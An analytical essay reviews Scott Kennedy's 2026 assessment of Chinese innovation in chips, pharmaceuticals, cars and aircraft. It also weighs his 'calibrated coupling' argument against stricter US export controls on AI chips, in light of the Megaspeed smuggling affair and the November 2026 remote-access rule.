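SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now ranks third in the world among companies that make chips to other firms' designs, behind Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. But Kennedy puts it at least two to three generations behind TSMC. Its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, is reportedly 20–40%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Kennedy does not say which chips or processes these figures cover, and yields vary with both. SMIC also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which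 print the circuits, and he concludes that it will be unable to make chips smaller than 7 nanometers.

China has made progress elsewhere. Yangtze Memory makes storage chips with more than 232 layers, which brings it closer to its South Korean rivals. Huawei's Ascend processors are the most serious Chinese alternative to those of Nvidia, the American company with more than 90% of the world market for graphics processors used in AI. But all the Chinese designers compete for the same limited production capacity at SMIC and any other domestic plant that can make their chips.

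Both halves of the label have problems. Chinese drug companies also trail American ones, yet Kennedy counts them as a success because they are catching up. In chips he thinks the gap may widen, since Nvidia and TSMC are advancing too, so calling the chip effort a "failure" depends on a forecast. He attributes the disruption to China's cheap, expanding output of older kinds of chip and to a race between governments to subsidize and restrict the industry, but Washington is responsible for much of that race. By April Kennedy was describing the results in chips as "quite mixed", which is easier to defend.

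The market figures in Kennedy's report support his view of the size of the gap. American companies account for just over half of the world's chip shipments, and Chinese companies for 4.5%. American chip companies spend 17.7% of their sales revenue on R&D, nearly twice the Chinese rate of 9.2%. The shipment figures are based on each company's home country, so a chip designed by an American company counts as American even if TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

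However, China now makes AI chips that work, though they are less powerful than Nvidia's. T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba, produced 100,000 in 2025. Cambricon has a chip that is useful for inference (running a finished model for users) but not for training a new model. "Failure" still describes China's position at the leading edge, but it is too harsh for chips that can already run AI models.

Speakers at a panel described in Stanford REAP's *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated* pointed to the AI models that Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies let anyone download. People around the world use them, often because they are cheaper and good enough for most purposes. The big American laboratories may lead on benchmarks, but that does not guarantee that more people will adopt their models.

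Kennedy's verdict concerns semiconductors, so this does not refute it. AI companies can make up for weak domestic chips with foreign hardware and more efficient training, so a strong Chinese model is poor evidence that Chinese chips are strong. For the same reason, reading "disruptive failure" as a judgment on Chinese AI would be badly misleading. Kennedy's table does not classify AI, which is a significant gap because Chinese models are spreading abroad even where they are not the best.

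### Will the pattern last?

Kennedy thinks these differences between industries will persist. He argues that China does best where the technology is moderately difficult, companies can learn gradually, and large-scale production lowers costs. It also does well where foreign companies share technology, as in pharmaceuticals, or neglect it, as carmakers did with batteries. It struggles where a product is extremely complex and sells in small numbers, or where the leaders guard their advantage, as in chips.

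Weaknesses in Chinese policy add to the problem. The government has so many priorities that it hardly focuses on any of them, and it favors state-owned and local companies regardless of merit. Weak companies stay in business too long, which leads to repeated gluts.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, is more optimistic about China's progress. Its 2024 report *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* found that China did not yet lead overall, but that its companies would probably match or overtake Western ones in many industries within a decade or so. Kyle Chan, whom Kennedy thanks in his report, takes a similar view. In Brookings' *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan*, he says he used to want the United States to "run faster" and now wants it to "run even faster", because China is progressing so quickly in AI, robotics,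 biotechnology and clean energy.

The two sides largely agree that China's record today is mixed, but they disagree about whether the weak industries are simply at an earlier stage than the strong ones. Kennedy explicitly rejects that idea. His best evidence is aircraft, since China has been trying to build airliners since the 1970s.

Two of his four cases should make him less confident in his forecast that the other two industries will stay where they are. He writes that no one would have predicted the success in pharmaceuticals two decades ago, and that even five years ago the transformation of the car industry seemed entirely unlikely. He also worked out his explanation from industries whose results he already knew. Four cases, like the three industries in his 2005 comparison, are too few to show which difference matters most. In chips, for example, large-scale production is also a great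 advantage, which by his account should favor China.

### Military technology and 5G

Kennedy also asks whether better technology has made China more powerful. He concludes that military-civil fusion, China's program to strengthen its military with civilian companies and technology, has probably not improved its weapons much overall, partly because the armed forces and commercial companies distrust each other. He does see likely contributions from companies in AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones. Specialized funds for the program totaled $108.5 billion from 2012 to 2020, while Huawei alone spent almost twice that on R&D. Kennedy cites a Georgetown University study of almost 3,000 AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. More than 70% of the companies that won at least two were not traditional military suppliers. In his heading for this finding, he writes that most of the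 contracts went to commercial companies, but the figure is a share of companies rather than contracts, and 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies and other regular suppliers.

China's influence has grown more clearly in technical standards. China could not get its own companies to adopt WAPI in 2004, but two decades later Huawei had more accepted contributions to 5G standards than any other organization, and three other Chinese organizations were in the top ten. In 3GPP, the main body that writes mobile standards, Chinese experts lead more working groups than experts from any other country. Experts told Kennedy that such counts may overstate China's role, because American and European companies still have great influence over the core technology. He finds that China has been unable to dominate standards in any sector or change how the system works.

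### The slow tech dragon

Kennedy has lately revived the dragon metaphor he used in 2017, when the "fat" dragon was a China that turned money into too little technology. He called a December 2025 video "The Slow Tech Dragon: Is It Here To Stay?", and his CSIS biography lists a South China Morning Post interview about the "slow tech dragon" on 28 September 2026. The Harvard University Asia Center also announced a talk by Kennedy called "The Slow Tech Dragon: The Material and Ideational Sources of a Slumping Economy". "Slow", then, refers to the economy, whose growth is declining because China does not get enough growth from its quickly advancing technology.

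As evidence, Kennedy points out that productivity gains now contribute almost nothing to China's growth, and that the digital economy accounts for about 10% of GDP, too little to replace real estate, which once made up as much as 30%. He adds that hundreds of millions of rural people never finished high school and cannot take most high-tech jobs.

In October 2025 he and the economist Scott Rozelle went further in a Foreign Policy article titled "China's Tech Obsession Is Weighing Down Its Economy". That claim is harder to prove. Subsidies that keep weak companies alive do waste capital, but China also has a property slump, heavy debt and an aging population, and growth would probably have slowed even without a drive for technology.

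## What does he think US policy on chips and technology ties should be?

Kennedy wants the United States to keep many of its technology ties with China but cut those that help the Chinese military. In the last chapter of *The Power of Innovation*, he says Washington should adjust the nature and extent of the relationship to suit American interests in each industry and policy area. He calls this calibrated coupling, a term that George Gilboy of MIT suggested to him in 2022 and that he applied to scholarly exchange in 2024. Kennedy and Jude Blanchette had published an early sketch of the idea in November 2019 as "managed interdependence".

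### Engagement, decoupling and de-risking

Supporters of engagement, the American approach for decades, expected deep ties to make both countries richer and to draw China into the existing international order. Supporters of decoupling believe these ties bring few benefits and serious dangers. De-risking became the dominant term after Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed it in March 2023 as an alternative to decoupling.

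Kennedy thinks supporters of engagement with China ignored the risks, while those who favor decoupling ignore the benefits of ties. In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 AmCham China interview, he said that this nuance comes naturally to companies, but that it is harder to persuade policymakers that business with China can serve more than corporate profit. He accepts that many of the restrictions since 2017 were a necessary correction.

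Calibrated coupling is fairly close to de-risking in practice, despite the different names, because both keep some ties and cut others. Kennedy says some form of de-risking would probably be necessary where the two sides cannot overcome their distrust. The main difference is that he also asks officials to count what the United States loses by cutting a tie, as he does in his argument about scholarly exchange. That is useful, but it does not settle many cases, since two officials could both accept calibrated coupling and still disagree about which chips to restrict.

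Kennedy would vary restrictions by industry. In pharmaceuticals and aircraft, where China has not upset the global industry, he would impose only limited safeguards, such as protection for clinical trial data and jet engine technology. In electric vehicles, he supports tariffs that match measured subsidies or dumping, as the European Union's do. He argues that the Biden administration's 100% tariff was an arbitrary rate meant to block sales altogether. He would also consider Chinese investment in joint ventures if American partners control them and the Chinese side transfers technology, terms much like those China long imposed on foreign carmakers.

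He also wants selective support for American industry, but not a spending race with China. He writes that the United States would have to spend ten times as much of its GDP on industrial policy to rival China. In *Red Ink*'s comparable figures for 2019, China's share of GDP is just over four times the American share, so a multiple of ten requires a broader or more recent figure for China.

### Four risks of a defensive policy

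Kennedy makes four arguments against relying mainly on restrictions. The first is that supply chains for advanced technology run through many countries, so each new rule creates disputes with American companies and foreign governments.

Restrictions also tend to spread. The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. It started with the most advanced chips, but by the end of its term it had extended restrictions to older kinds of chips and the entire auto industry. Kennedy blames poor initial targeting, the way companies respond to rules, and retaliation between the two governments. But a longer list is not always a sign of failure. Washington restricted Chinese connected cars largely because of the data they collect, a risk Kennedy also takes seriously.

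His third argument is that restrictions can speed up the Chinese progress they are meant to slow. His most detailed example is Huawei. In 2019 the United States put the company on its Entity List, which generally bars a company from buying US technology without a license. The order also mentioned Huawei's work in international standards bodies, and some of these bodies suspended the company. Most lifted the suspension within a week or two, he told AmCham China, but American companies faced legal risk in meetings with Huawei until Washington fully clarified the rule in 2024. Meanwhile, Huawei developed NearLink, a rival to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and HarmonyOS, an operating system that ran on 36 million devices by the end of 2025.

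The standards clause was plainly a mistake, but Kennedy attributes too much to it. The Entity List also cut Huawei off from Google's software and American components, which alone would have given it reason to build its own operating system. The example is better evidence that the listing as a whole, rather than the standards clause, encouraged Huawei to replace American technology. For standards bodies, Kennedy now recommends "vigilant openness", which means letting Chinese companies take part while Western officials and experts watch for abuse.

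Finally, the United States might isolate itself instead of China. Officials from partner countries in Europe and the Indo-Pacific told Kennedy they shared American worries but opposed a strategy based purely on reducing ties with China. Several said, without prompting, that they wanted to stay "indispensable" to China as suppliers. Kennedy thinks Washington has made cooperation harder by imposing steep tariffs on these countries.

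He is particularly concerned that the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States restrict goods made abroad with American technology, angers allies and gives other governments a precedent. He writes that China's October 2025 rules on rare earths were "certainly inspired" by it. The American rule may well explain the form of the Chinese rules, but not China's willingness to use rare earths for leverage. According to CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), China has used such restrictions this way for years.

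### Benefits and safeguards

Kennedy lists seven benefits of well-managed ties. Sales to China pay for American research, and demanding Chinese customers push companies to improve their products. American companies also gain access to Chinese talent and to technologies in which China leads. He considers the other three benefits matters of national security as well as business: Chinese industry stays within Western-led technology ecosystems, Americans can see how good Chinese technology is, and Washington keeps some leverage.

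Leverage is the least secure of these benefits. A supplier has leverage only if it might stop supplying, but each time Washington cuts off a Chinese company, other Chinese companies have more reason to find other suppliers. Kennedy stresses both being a "reliable supplier" and keeping the ability to impose costs, and these aims conflict.

He does not ask Washington to trust Chinese assurances that buyers will keep American technology out of military hands. Instead he proposes seven safeguards:

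- on-site inspections to verify compliance with export controls;
- detailed reviews of Chinese investments that raise security concerns;
- American majority ownership and technology transfer in joint ventures in chosen industries;
- strict rules on how Chinese investors collect, store and use data;
- reviews of Chinese products that contain software based in China;
- tracking tools, such as digital watermarks on chips;
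- detailed monitoring of global supply chains, to catch overdependence on China early.

Kennedy concedes that these safeguards are not foolproof. They would also take a lot of work for government agencies to run, and he says little about the staff or money the agencies would need.

### What have the chip controls achieved?

The current controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 the department tightened the limits and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

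The second Trump administration has been less consistent. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for China, and by early 2026 it had set conditions for selling the much more powerful H200.

Kennedy is more comfortable with controls on companies than with controls on types of technology. Well over 1,000 of the almost 3,200 names on the Entity List are Chinese, and he sees no strong basis for challenging individual listings, since officials usually rely on classified intelligence. He would consider merging the list with two others that the Pentagon and Treasury keep, or putting all three under one body. Rules on types of chip trouble him more, because what counts as advanced keeps changing, American companies design around each limit, and China's own chips improve. The rules have also pushed Chinese manufacturers toward older kinds of chip, where they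 take sales from Western companies.

Kennedy says restrictions on chips and equipment appear to have slowed China's progress in computing power in the short run. He also says Chinese investment has risen rapidly, and that there are signs of progress in AI processors, memory and some equipment. None of these products matches the world's best, but he thinks they could eventually be adequate substitutes.

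The two claims are compatible because they cover different periods. Export controls can set China back several years and still leave it with stronger domestic suppliers. But to say that the controls backfired, Kennedy would have to show that China is ahead of where it would have been without them. His evidence is that investment and progress followed the controls, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Kennedy himself told AmCham China that the country's industrial policy for chips dates from 1994.

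Kennedy offers a plausible mechanism, similar to the one in his old steel cases. Chinese companies that can buy a better foreign product have little reason to invest in a domestic one, and the controls removed that option. His wording has become more cautious. His November 2024 Foreign Affairs article was titled "How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired", but in the 2026 report he describes backfiring as a risk, though he rates its chances as "quite high".

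His forecasts for chips differ too. In the report he thinks China's gap with the leaders may widen, but in the AmCham interview he expected China to keep narrowing it, with lithography the harder problem. If the gap widens, the controls are probably doing much of what Washington intended, so his case against them depends on the forecast that it will narrow.

### Nvidia and AMD

Kennedy wrote, "without endorsing any specific decision", that the administration's decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain advanced AI chips to China "could potentially be viewed as aligned" with calibrated coupling. He said the same of the administration's deal over TikTok. As he understood the chip decision, its conditions were meant to preserve the American lead and avoid helping China's most advanced AI models, which could benefit its military.

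He added that the two decisions did not form a clear and consistent strategy, and that critics could portray them as unworkable or as self-serving for the administration and its allies. Kennedy approves of conditional sales in principle, but he has not said that Nvidia should sell the H200 to China.

He also thinks Washington undermined its own policy when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was in America's interest to keep China "addicted" to American technology. Kennedy writes that the remark confirmed Chinese officials' suspicions about the sales and led them to push domestic alternatives harder. In August 2025 Chinese officials told technology companies to stop ordering the H20.

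### The case for stricter controls

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, draws the opposite lesson from Beijing's behavior. In *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Has Their Own Lab*, Scissors (2026) argues that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others fail to grasp Xi's intent to make China less dependent on the world, and ignore his successes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants tighter controls to preserve the American lead in AI. Neither directs his argument at Kennedy.

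Kennedy anticipates Scissors's objection and replies that Chinese leaders cannot easily turn a policy of self-reliance into commercial success, and that even a delay benefits American suppliers. The H20 episode counts against this reply. Chinese companies had ordered the chips, consistent with his argument, but the government told them to stop. Lutnick's remark may have provoked that instruction, but Beijing's power to overrule Chinese buyers limits how much dependence Washington can create by selling chips.

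In *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, it enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

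| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every column. But Kennedy argues that controls themselves make Chinese output grow faster, which would move China from one column to another. If output grows slowly under the transactional policy and fast under the strict one, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under both. On these figures, even a strong version of his argument only makes the two policies equal by 2030, after several years in which strict controls gave the United States a much larger lead. The balance could shift against controls after that, once China has a larger chip industry of its own.

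Timing matters so much because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group says that Anthropic, an AI company, and many advocates of tight controls think the United States has a limited period in which to use its advantage in computing power. They also argue that it can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. If they are right, a delay of a few years could outweigh the later losses Kennedy expects. Huang and others regard self-improving AI as another step in normal development, and if so, the long-run losses matter more. Kennedy's report does not address this question, although the value of the delay depends on it.

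### The Nvidia affair and the November rule

Events in November 2026 tested both sides of the argument. Leaks linked Huang to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive at the board's request. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no license for these sales because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

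Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang told senators in December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire thinks this was at least a massive compliance failure and warns against leaving enforcement to companies.

The affair poses a problem for calibrated coupling, because conditional sales depend on effective checks. The inspections and chip tracking Kennedy proposes are meant to address this problem, so the affair supports adopting them. But it also shows how far the existing checks fell short, and until better ones work, his own reasoning supports tighter restrictions on the most sensitive chips.

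The government responded in mid-November with a rule on remote access, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that data centers now need a license to use controlled chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Exporters need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered users. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

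This rule fits Kennedy's prediction that controls spread well, since a policy aimed at China now covers five more countries. But the rule spread because Chinese companies were renting what they could not buy, and narrower controls would have left that loophole open. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting such loopholes. McGuire expects Congress to go further by the end of the year, with bills to bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and to ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

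Others take positions closer to Kennedy's. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argues that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and prefers targeted enforcement. Kennedy's CSIS colleague Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, had concluded in September that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment at home. The two camps agree most on enforcement. Rhodium Group also says that closing off ways around the controls is necessary under either policy.

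### Beijing's confidence and the summits

Kennedy has been writing about China's confidence in dealing with American pressure since the tariff fight of early 2025. That April he published "Why Beijing Thinks It Can Beat Trump" in Foreign Policy. In *The Power of Innovation*, he says China responds to pressure by developing substitutes, copying American methods of control, and sending more exports and investment to other parts of the world. In August 2026 he and Claire Reade called new American tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, "a risky gambit", according to CSIS's list of publications.

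He expected little from Xi's visit to Washington the following month. Kennedy (2026), in *The U.S.-China Summit*, predicted that the meeting would probably extend the current period of stability. But he argued that its ambitions were so small beside the world's problems that they pointed to a growing vacuum of global leadership. The results were modest. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports new mechanisms on trade and investment and the launch of a government dialogue on AI, but no resolution of the disputes over Taiwan and technology. The remote-access rule followed less than eight weeks later, so any stability did not extend to chips.

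Kennedy anticipated the AI talks in a video ten days before the summit, in which he and Ilaria Mazzocco, his deputy at CSIS, discussed why AI safeguards could take center stage. On 18 September, NPR cited Kennedy, who organizes track-2 dialogues himself, in a story on unofficial US-China talks about AI. Those talks were already active before the leaders met.

But he has written little about AI safety, such as which dangerous uses of AI the two governments should limit or how each could check on the other. His work on AI mostly concerns chips, military use and technical standards. Perhaps the closest he comes in the 2026 report is suggesting embedded code in AI-made videos as one of several ways to track the misuse of American technology.
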